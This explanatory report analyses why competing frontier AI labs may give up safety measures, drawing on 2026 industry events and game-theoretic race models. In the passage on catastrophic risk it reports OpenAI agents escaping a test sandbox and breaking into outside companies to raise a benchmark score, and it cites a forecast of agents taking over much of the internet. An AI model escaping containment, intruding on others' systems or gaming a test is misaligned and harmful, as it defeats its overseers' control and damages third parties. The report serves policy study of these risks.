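# Leading AI labs giving up safety measures under competition: causes, warning signs and forecasts for 2026 to 2036

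## What it means for a leading lab to forgo safety measures

The companies that build the most capable AI models devote some of their staff, computing power and time to preventing those models from causing serious harm. Researchers have argued for years that competition could erode this work. A company that fears losing to a rival may test a new model for less time, loosen the conditions it set for release, or disband the team that looks for dangers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI, and by 2026 senior people at several leading companies were making it too.

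### The leading labs and their safety work

A leading lab is a developer whose models are at or near the most capable in the world. Forecasters often narrow this definition, for instance by requiring a minimum amount of training compute. In December 2026, three companies met every version of the definition: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest model third in mid-November, behind one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, it had ranked another Google model first (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), though models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese Kimi series beat that model on a test of office work.

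Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Companies this close together have more reason to trade safety for speed than a company with a long lead.

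The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades a wider group of nine companies, adding Meta, xAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese firms Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, chose the nine partly to cover different regions, so not all of them count as leading labs.

Safety measures are the staff, compute, testing time, safeguards and release conditions that a developer uses to prevent serious harm from its models. Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers intend and to detect when it does not. OpenAI told the institute that it has teams on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on oversight and control, and on scheming, in which a model conceals its aims. Other staff test for dangerous capabilities by trying to draw out a model's best performance at tasks such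 as mounting a cyberattack or designing a pathogen, since a determined attacker would do the same. Misuse safeguards, such as request filters and refusal training, are meant to stop attackers after release. Security staff guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards.

Managers can also delay or withhold a model, and Anthropic did both in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the company announced Claude Mythos in April without releasing it, and that the model had found and exploited flaws present in widely used software for nearly two decades. In November, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

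Many developers combine these measures in a safety framework, a published policy stating which model capabilities require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies usually cover evaluations for severe risks, information security, deployment safeguards, and accountability inside the company. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

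Safety measures cost money, and a lab that delays a release also loses time to rivals. Askell and colleagues consider being willing to delay a release or abandon a project part of responsible development. They expect companies to have the most to lose from doing so when being first is very valuable.

### Degrees of forgoing

A lab can forgo safety measures partly or entirely. Shortening safety tests is probably the hardest change to see from outside, because the safety team and policy stay in place. But testers have fewer days to draw out a dangerous capability, and outside experts may receive the model too late for their findings to affect its release.

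A lab can also let safety work shrink relative to the rest of the company. If the safety staff doubles while the total staff quadruples, safety's share of the staff halves, even though management can truthfully say the safety team grew. Outsiders can seldom check this share. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff were on their safety teams, Z.ai answered "10+", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers.

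Weakening a release condition changes what a company must do after a bad test result, but not its research or tests. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models came near specified danger thresholds. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 revision kept a promise to delay development where needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The obligation therefore ends if a rival gets close enough. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. This is a reason to discount the letter grades somewhat, but a weaker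 reason to doubt the finding about pledges, because readers can check it against the policies themselves.

Some companies publish little or nothing about their precautions. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published safety framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. A lack of published information proves little about what a company does, and the institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. Z.ai, for example, described a "Safety Center" that works on filters and on preventing jailbreaks, which are tricks users employ to get past a model's safeguards.

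In the most extreme case, a lab has no internal safety team, meaning no employees whose job is to reduce the risks of the company's own models. The forecasting site Metaculus has asked whether a leading lab will have no such team. The institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a "meaningful" safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had lost safety staff. What counts as "meaningful" is a matter of judgement, and xAI did not answer the survey.

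These degrees do not follow a fixed order. xAI has published a safety framework but, according to the reviewers, has no real team to carry it out, while Z.ai has a team but no framework. A lab may also keep a large safety team but release models before the team has finished its work.

### Three routes to the same state

A lab that reached the frontier without ever building safety measures has not given any up under competition, though from outside it can look identical to a lab that has, if neither has a safety team. A newcomer can catch up by learning from the leaders' research and hiring some of their staff, and nothing obliges it to copy their precautions. Its managers may also think that others should take the precautions. Mistral responded to its failing grade by saying that it releases its models' weights so that the businesses using them can add the controls their own setting requires.

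A lab may also drop safety measures for reasons other than competition. Its leaders may have decided the danger was small, quarrelled with the safety staff, or wanted to spend the money on something else. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as quoted by Lawfare. His complaint is consistent with a company that simply prefers products or one that rushes them out because its rivals are doing so.

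A lab fits the race scenario only if it drops its safety measures because of competitive pressure, meaning that it would have kept them if its rivals had kept theirs or if it had been further ahead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. His statement is direct testimony about motive and matches the wording of the revised policy, but it is also the explanation that reflects best on the company, because it attributes the decision to competitors. Rivals' conduct is therefore better evidence than a company's account of itself, though both are often too thin to establish why a lab dropped a measure.

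An agreement among the leading labs could save safety measures that each would willingly keep if the others did. It would do much less about a lab whose leaders think the danger is imaginary, because they have no reason to sign. Forecasts also need to separate these cases, since a question based only on whether a safety team exists would count a lab that never had one together with a lab that gave one up to compete.

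### Racing to the bottom and to the top

In a race to the bottom, each competitor cuts safety because the others do or might, and all of them end up worse off. Askell and colleagues describe how this happens. Several companies are working on similar systems, and each would rather finish first than second, and second than third. One company spends less on safety and moves faster. This improves its expected place and worsens its rivals', so they cut their own safety spending to catch up. The companies end up in roughly the same places as if none had made cuts, but with more dangerous products. Each would have preferred that they all maintain their safety spending, but none could bring that about alone. In an extreme case, safety falls so far that even the winner gains little from winning.

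Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not generally forgo safety measures to get there. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. They expect these forces to be weaker for AI because buyers cannot judge a model's safety, developers have trouble predicting how it will fail, and the damage from a large accident could exceed what any company could pay. Their argument depends on companies gaining from speed, and they concede that late entrants often do better than pioneers in other markets. They treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to examine a bad case.

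Five pressures recur in explanations of why a lab might forgo safety measures. One is the reward for being first, which includes customers who find it hard to switch and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. A second is that much of the harm from a failure would fall on people outside the company, and the developer leaves this harm, known as the hazard externality, out of its calculations. A third is uncertainty about rivals, because a lab that cannot see how careful the others are may assume the worst and act on it. A fourth is that investors want returns on very expensive training runs, and Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024 that companies would therefore discard safety commitments once they became inconvenient. The fifth is competition between states. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of slowing down, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause",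 in remarks reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

People inside the labs describe their position in much the same way. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). The statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure". The signatures are good evidence that insiders feel this pressure, but they do not show how much it has reduced safety work.

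Others claim that competition produces a race to the top, in which developers copy one another's safety practices as they compete for staff, customers and reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives recruitment as his main example. Anthropic asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterward. He offers no figures, and Anthropic's founding strategy is based on the race-to-the-top claim. He also calls the race to the bottom "very real" and presents the race to the top as a counterweight. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, goes further, arguing that the pressure to release new models has itself created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for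 faults that annoy paying customers, such as a model ignoring instructions, but less so for rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company must stay near the front to lead by example, which speeds up the race in capabilities. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, but also gives a company's example more force. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the safety practices that spread are strong enough, and Mowshowitz thinks they are not. Labs can compete on safety practices and capabilities at the same time. In the first half of 2026, as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, several labs published fuller safety frameworks, while pledges to pause grew weaker.

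### Why the scenario matters for catastrophic risk

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class race dynamics as a risk amplifier, meaning that they make every other danger from AI more likely and more severe. A hurried lab is more likely to miss that its model can help a terrorist or that the model pursues aims nobody gave it. Society tolerates some haste with most products because people learn from accidents and fix the design. Grey and Segerie stress that this fails for the worst outcomes, such as a permanent loss of human control, because nobody could apply the lesson afterward.

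Competition shortens both the testing before a model's release and the time between its first use and the arrival of a more capable successor. During that second period, users, outside researchers and the lab itself might notice faults the testers missed. Cutting both is worse than cutting either alone, because a lab that tests briefly but then waits can still find a fault while the model is too weak to do great damage. If the successor is already in training, the fault may pass into a stronger system before anyone understands it.

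An incident in July 2026 is an example of such a warning. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The economic damage was minimal, and OpenAI paused some of its model development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. This is one executive's forecast, and he uses it to argue for pacing, which means limiting the growth of capabilities to a rate that safety work can keep up with.

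Frequent releases are not dangerous in themselves, because testers have less new behaviour to find when a model improves only slightly on the last. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks that autumn, but the fourth scored only one point higher than the third. Large improvements in quick succession are more worrying, and AI's growing role in its own development makes them more likely. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, so an undetected fault in one model could affect how the next is built.

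## Models of a single choice between speed and safety

Economists and game theorists have tried to model when competition would lead labs to forgo safety measures. In the simplest models, each lab chooses once between speed and safety, and the modeller calculates which choice is better for the lab.

### Two labs and one prize

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each must choose to be careful or hasty without seeing the other's choice. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one is hasty and the other careful, the hasty lab wins 80% of the time. A hasty winner causes a disaster, which leaves both labs with nothing, with probability d, while a careful winner never does.

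Two careful labs therefore have an expected payoff of 50 each. A hasty lab facing a careful one wins 80% of the time but keeps the prize only if no disaster follows, so its expected payoff is 80(1 − d) and its careful rival's is 20. Two hasty labs have an expected payoff of 50(1 − d) each.

| One lab's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 50 | 20 |
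| Lab is hasty | 80(1 − d) | 50(1 − d) |

Against a careful rival, a lab does better by hurrying if 80(1 − d) is more than 50, which means d is below 0.375. Against a hasty rival, it does better by hurrying if 50(1 − d) is more than 20, which means d is below 0.6. So if d is below 0.375, hurrying is better whatever the rival does, and the result is a race to the bottom in which both labs hurry. At d = 0.3, each lab expects 35 instead of the 50 it would get if both were careful, and there is a 30% chance of disaster. If d is above 0.6, being careful is better whatever the rival does.

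When d is between 0.375 and 0.6, each lab does best by copying the other. Both labs being careful and both being hasty are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing its own choice alone. At d = 0.5, two careful labs get 50 each and two hasty labs get 25 each, but a lab that is careful while the other is hasty gets only 20. Labs in this range can end up racing simply because each expects the other to.

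The labs act on their own estimate of the risk, d, so a lab that puts it at 10% will hurry even if the true figure is 70%. They also ignore losses to everyone else, a hazard externality, so a public loss of 10,000 from a disaster would not change any of the thresholds.

A loss that falls on the labs themselves does change the thresholds. Suppose a disaster caused by either lab makes both lose 100 in addition to the prize. Being hasty is then the better choice against a careful rival only if d is below 0.19, and against a hasty rival only if d is below 0.43. But the labs can still get stuck being hasty. At d = 0.4, two hasty labs each expect to lose 10, but a lab that switched to being careful on its own would expect to lose 12, because its rival would probably win and might cause the disaster anyway.

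*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case of this logic, in which a catastrophe hurts every player equally. Its size therefore cancels out when a player decides how early to deploy, and even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. In the two-lab game, the size cancels out only partly, because a second hasty lab raises the chance of disaster from 0.8d to d. Fear of a catastrophe restrains a lab more when the lab thinks its own haste adds more to the danger.

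### Skill, enmity and the number of teams

Real labs can choose any amount of safety, and some are better at building AI than others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both facts in what became the standard model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first advanced AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

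A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds another team winning. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins 1/n of the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But its own victories also become riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(e × n), and the chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(e × n). If μ is at least e × n, the teams choose complete safety.

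The formula shows why more teams mean more danger. A team suffers from its own recklessness only when it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. The formula also includes the importance of skill, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Less capable teams therefore take more risk.

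If every team knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. The runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e), or win by undercutting the leader's safety level, s, by slightly more than Δ, which is worth at most s − Δ. It holds back as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or chooses complete safety if Δ is larger than e. A leader with a small margin therefore takes almost no precautions, which is the most worrying result for today's closely matched leading labs.

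The table applies these formulas to a race with μ = 2, where the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as going from no safety to complete safety.

| Chance of disaster when μ = 2 | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
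| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every case in the table, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks with safety in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more competitors.

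The percentages are useful for comparing races, but they are not estimates of real risk, because nobody has measured μ or e for AI companies. The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that the race ends with the first success. Later authors have changed these assumptions and found that some of the results no longer hold.

### Knowing where rivals stand

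In the table, the race is more dangerous when teams know more. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that outsiders might in some circumstances encourage teams to keep their capabilities secret. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. Public rankings have since given the leading labs a fair idea of how capable one another's released models are, but the labs know less about unreleased ones.

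Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the warning about knowledge holds only in some races. They model two states competing for a military technology, with the same trade-off between safety and performance, but luck also affects who wins. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A side whose performance is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time when m = 1 and more than 99% of the time when m = 10. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which the smallest lead guarantees victory.

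Learning a rival's capability can make a competitor more or less careful. Two competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, because extra risk is unlikely to change who wins, while two who discover that they are nearly level both cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. Their historical example is the American atomic bomb project, which went ahead partly because the United States did not know how little progress Germany had made. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

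More decisive races are also usually more dangerous in themselves, because each cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. The same is true in the two-lab game. If a hasty lab were certain to beat a careful one, haste would be the better choice against a careful rival up to d = 0.5, and against a hasty rival at any risk short of certain disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness where researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high decisiveness where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier AI has features of both. Labs have made much of their progress by enlarging and refining known methods, which favours the leading lab, but an unexpected research idea can still let another lab overtake it.

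They also drop the assumption that only the winner can do damage, and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's carelessness matters. Each side benefits from the other's safety efforts and is tempted to contribute less of its own. This version is closer to the AI industry, where several labs run powerful models at once and a disaster could start at a lab that isn't in the lead.

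These results concern what labs know about each other's capabilities, not about each other's safety practices. A lab that can see a rival keeping its safety measures has less reason to fear being the only careful one. Rules that make labs publish their safety practices therefore need not carry the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in publishing each team's progress.

### More labs, and who pays for them

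Governments can block a merger or fund a newcomer, so it matters for competition policy whether five labs are more dangerous than two. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines this question. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety delays AGI's arrival but lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, which the paper calls "doom".

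In this model, the industry's total resources stay fixed and are divided among more firms. Each firm then puts a larger share into speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and the AGI it produces is more dangerous. A likely reason, which also underlies Armstrong and colleagues' formula, is that a firm's safety work protects it only if that firm builds AGI first, and each firm is less likely to do so when it has more competitors.

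Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they now expect to lose more than they gain from reaching AGI. Dziuda explained in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. The two hasty labs that each expected to lose 10 were in the same position. This could explain why executives warn of disaster while spending billions to get ahead, and why some ask for rules that would bind everyone. However, an executive who thinks the danger is real but small would do the same.

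The result assumes a fixed pool of resources, so how well it applies to a new competitor depends on where that competitor's resources come from. The assumption fits when a regulator splits a large lab in two, because the same chips and researchers then have more owners. It fits less well when investors give a newcomer money that the existing labs would never have received, because the industry then has more to spend on both speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms can work on both speed and safety, but above that number they increase the danger. The researchers conclude that limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them may work better than simply restricting computing power.

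One of the three had reached a different answer on his own a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). His model leaves out resources. Players decide how tightly to restrict their technology, and the only drawback of tighter restrictions is reduced competitive strength. A catastrophe strikes everyone if the least restricted technology crosses an unknown danger threshold. A lone developer is again safer than two rivals, but three or more rivals are also safer than two, provided that the players fear the catastrophe more than they value the prize. In a larger field, a small advantage is less likely to change who wins, so loosening restrictions brings less benefit. The part of his formula that represents this benefit falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.22 with three and 0.16 with five.

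The claim that more labs always mean more danger is less well supported than the claim that competition adds danger. Adding labs increases danger when rivals share a limited stock of chips and talent, but it may not when safety measures reduce only a lab's competitive strength.

Polborn's other main result does not depend on the number of players. In every stable outcome without random choices, all players adopt the same level of restraint, and the player most willing to gamble determines how much restraint they can sustain. A more cautious player gains nothing by showing more restraint than the rest, because the risk of catastrophe depends on the least restrained technology and extra restraint only lowers its own chance of winning. A single lab whose leaders never believed in the danger could therefore lead its rivals to drop safety measures they would otherwise have kept, though only the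 rivals would fit the race scenario.

### When care becomes the rational choice

Askell and colleagues turn the problem around and ask what would make a self-interested company cooperate, which in their terms means keeping its spending on responsible development at an acceptable level. Let p be the probability a company assigns to its rival cooperating. It should cooperate if

p × (payoff if both cooperate) + (1 − p) × (payoff if it cooperates alone)

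is greater than

p × (payoff if it alone defects) + (1 − p) × (payoff if both defect).

In the two-lab game, care is rational when p is greater than 1/d − 5/3. At d = 0.5, a lab needs to think it at least one-third likely that its rival will be careful. At d = 0.4, the minimum probability is five-sixths. Below d = 0.375, it would have to be above 1, so a lab would take advantage of its rival even if it were certain the rival would be careful.

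Askell and colleagues draw five conditions from the inequality. Cooperation becomes more attractive when

- a company is more confident that others will cooperate;
- it expects to gain more if everyone does;
- it would lose less by cooperating alone;
- it would gain less by exploiting others' cooperation; and
- it expects a worse result if nobody cooperates.

The first condition concerns trust, while the other four change the payoffs. The two-lab game shows why those four matter most when labs think the risk is fairly low. Meetings and public promises can help two labs that would each be careful if they expected the other to be. But if labs would exploit a careful rival, their payoffs have to change.

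Sharing the prize is one such change. Suppose the winner must give 30 of its 100 to the loser. A lab then gains by rushing against a careful rival only if d is below 0.21, instead of 0.375, because winning is worth less and losing is less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies this idea to Armstrong and colleagues' model. If firms agree to share the profits before anyone has a clear lead, the agreement can in theory produce complete safety and leave every firm better off. A lab that already expects to win has less to gain from signing. The agreement would also have to hold once one lab owed its rivals a very large sum.

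Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If a company has more to gain from cooperating, its rivals have better reason to expect it to, which makes them more willing to cooperate. Distrust can grow in the same way. Askell and colleagues add that in practice companies may cooperate to different degrees, may not realise that they are spending too little on safety, and may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. For example, a lab could cut its testing time by a third and sincerely claim to be cooperating, while a rival may treat the cut as a defection.

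The effect of one lab's promise to be careful depends on the model. In the two-lab game with d below 0.375, the rival hurries anyway, and the careful lab's expected payoff falls from 50(1 − d) to 20. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, according to the UChicago Harris summary, competitors should respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too, which can leave all of them better off. Firms in that model can adjust their speed by degrees, while labs in the two-lab game can only be hasty or careful. A rival that would never switch from hasty to fully careful might still slow down a little.

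### Safety that pays for itself

The models so far assume that safety only slows a lab down. Critics of the race argument reply that customers want safe products and courts punish dangerous ones, so a lab that cuts safety may fall behind. Askell and colleagues agree in principle that if companies and buyers both knew exactly how much harm a product was likely to do, companies could be expected to invest the socially optimal amount in safety.

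*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models how a lab could recover its safety spending through higher fees. Businesses that build products on the lab's AI model bear some of the costs when it fails, so they will pay more for a safer one. In the paper's analysis, competition among these businesses generally leads to more safety investment. This seems to contradict Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but the result provides little evidence about what happens when several labs race to release the next model.

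Customers' preferences can change the result of the two-lab game. If enough customers choose the careful lab that a hasty one beats it only 60% of the time, a lab benefits from haste against a careful rival only when d is below 0.17, and against a hasty rival only when d is below 0.2. If hasty and careful labs are equally likely to win, a lab never benefits from haste.

Liability also helps. If a lab that causes a disaster must pay 100 in damages, both original thresholds halve, to 0.19 and 0.3. An equal loss shared by both labs left the threshold for a lab facing a hasty rival at 0.43. Damages deter that lab more because it can avoid paying them by being careful, but it cannot avoid a disaster that its rival causes.

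These incentives weaken when the possible harm exceeds what a lab can pay. If a disaster would cost the public 10,000 and the responsible lab had to pay all of it, rushing against a careful rival would benefit the lab only if d were below 0.4%. But a lab that could pay only 100 before going bankrupt would count only that 100 as its loss, and the threshold would return to 19%. Liability can therefore deter a lab from risking ordinary accidents while doing little to deter it from risking a catastrophe with damages far beyond what it could pay.

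Customers also have little reason to pay for protecting strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It gives the example of fake intimate images, whose victims are usually not the lab's customers.

Research on other products partly supports the critics. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a review of this research, finds that a company's reputation can often make up for buyers' poor information about safety. However, this effect fades as more firms enter or their products become more alike, and the race models also predict trouble under these conditions. In theory, some liability generally helps, but empirical studies find that stricter liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety. Evidence from comparable industries does not strongly support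 either the claim that markets will keep labs careful or the claim that they cannot.

The disagreement depends largely on how long a lead lasts. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead with no final winner. A lab that releases a poor model can then lose customers and recover, and its rivals can learn from its mistake. Labs also have reason to protect their reputations because they expect future sales. If progress is sudden or very fast, however, a lab could gain an advantage before customers or courts have time to correct it. Both views could therefore be right at different times. Markets might restrain labs while leads are temporary, but no longer do so once a lab believes that the next lead could be permanent. AI systems that speed up AI research make that belief more plausible.

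How much safety work slows a lab down also matters, though the race models require only a modest slowdown. Askell and colleagues assume that a dollar spent on responsible development adds less to speed than a dollar spent elsewhere, though it may still add something. Safety work that also improves the product probably does add to speed, while withholding a finished model or testing it for rare disasters mostly causes delay. The models therefore give more reason to expect labs to cut release delays and catastrophe testing than to abandon safety work altogether.

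When each lab chooses only once, it cannot punish a rival for speeding up or reward it for holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed during the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the incentive to win the prize from the hazard externality, which is the risk a lab imposes on others. Laboratory experiments test whether people behave as such models predict.

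## Models in which rivals respond to each other over time

Leading labs release several models a year, so a lab that rushes one release will face the same rivals at the next. This can make care worthwhile even when haste would be the better choice in a single race. Suppose the labs in the two-lab game at d = 0.3 compete for a new prize of 100 every year, and a disaster destroys only that year's prize. A lab that hurries while its rival is careful expects 56 that year, rather than the 50 it would expect if both were careful. If the rival then hurries every year, the first lab does best to keep hurrying too, but it expects only 35 a year, so a single gain of 6 leads to a loss of 15 in every later year.

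Whether this threat keeps a lab careful depends on how much the lab cares about later years and how quickly its rival notices. Suppose each year matters half as much to the lab as the one before. Staying careful forever is worth 100 in total. Hurrying is worth 91 if the rival notices after one year, but 101.5 if the rival takes two. Even when rivals respond quickly, two labs will both hurry if each expects the other to hurry every year.

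A real catastrophe could also end the competition altogether, leaving no later years in which to punish anyone. Recent models include this possibility.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g. Since g is less than 1, a firm that keeps racing will eventually exceed the threshold.

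In this model, a disaster can strike at any time, but only while the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time) can grow as the frontier moves further above it. A pause does not end the danger at once, because existing AI models remain above the threshold until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

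When both firms reach the threshold, each can keep racing or pace, which means slowing to the safe speed g. If both race, their profits grow faster than if both pace by (1 − g)(α − β), since each firm's progress partly offsets the other's. A leader that paces while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. The model has three regions, depending on whether the effective hazard is below both amounts, between them, or above both. The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

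| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Either firm gains by breaking away from pacing |
| Between the two boundaries | Racing and pacing | Each firm does best by matching its rival |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does |

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them, so pacing together and racing together are both stable. Relative to its initial profit, each of two level firms gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.3448 by racing immediately and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would do better by pacing together.

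Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. If g rises to 0.9 in the example, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing is only slightly faster than pacing. However, fast safety progress keeps racing firms close to the threshold, so when the hazard grows in proportion to their distance from it, racing remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

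The gap between the two boundaries is (1 − g)β, so the more a firm loses from its rival's progress, the wider the range in which the outcome depends on expectations. With a constant hazard, stronger rivalry widens this range by lowering the first boundary, because racing together becomes less profitable and mutual restraint becomes worthwhile at lower levels of danger.

Firms that would otherwise pace will also race if the frontier is already far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed for too long. An agreement to pace can therefore become harder to reach the longer firms put it off.

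The model's main simplification is that the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a firm can move faster than its safety work but cannot cut it.

### Hidden progress and slow detection

Labs often use a model internally before they release it. An extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag, L, before a firm can see what its rival has built. A firm that stops pacing can race unseen for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). If the rival then races too, the lead remains.

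Pacing fails at any lag in the low-hazard region and can survive any lag in the high-hazard region. In between, it survives only if the lag is below a limit. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a limit of 0.61 units of time, in which two racing firms would raise their profits by about 84%. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit drops to 0.09 units, in which their profits would rise by only 9%. Firms that see less danger therefore need much faster information about each other to sustain pacing.

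When labs can change speed, knowing rivals' capabilities lets them respond to a breach before the rival benefits from it. This reverses Armstrong and colleagues' warning about such knowledge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, track their unreleased work.

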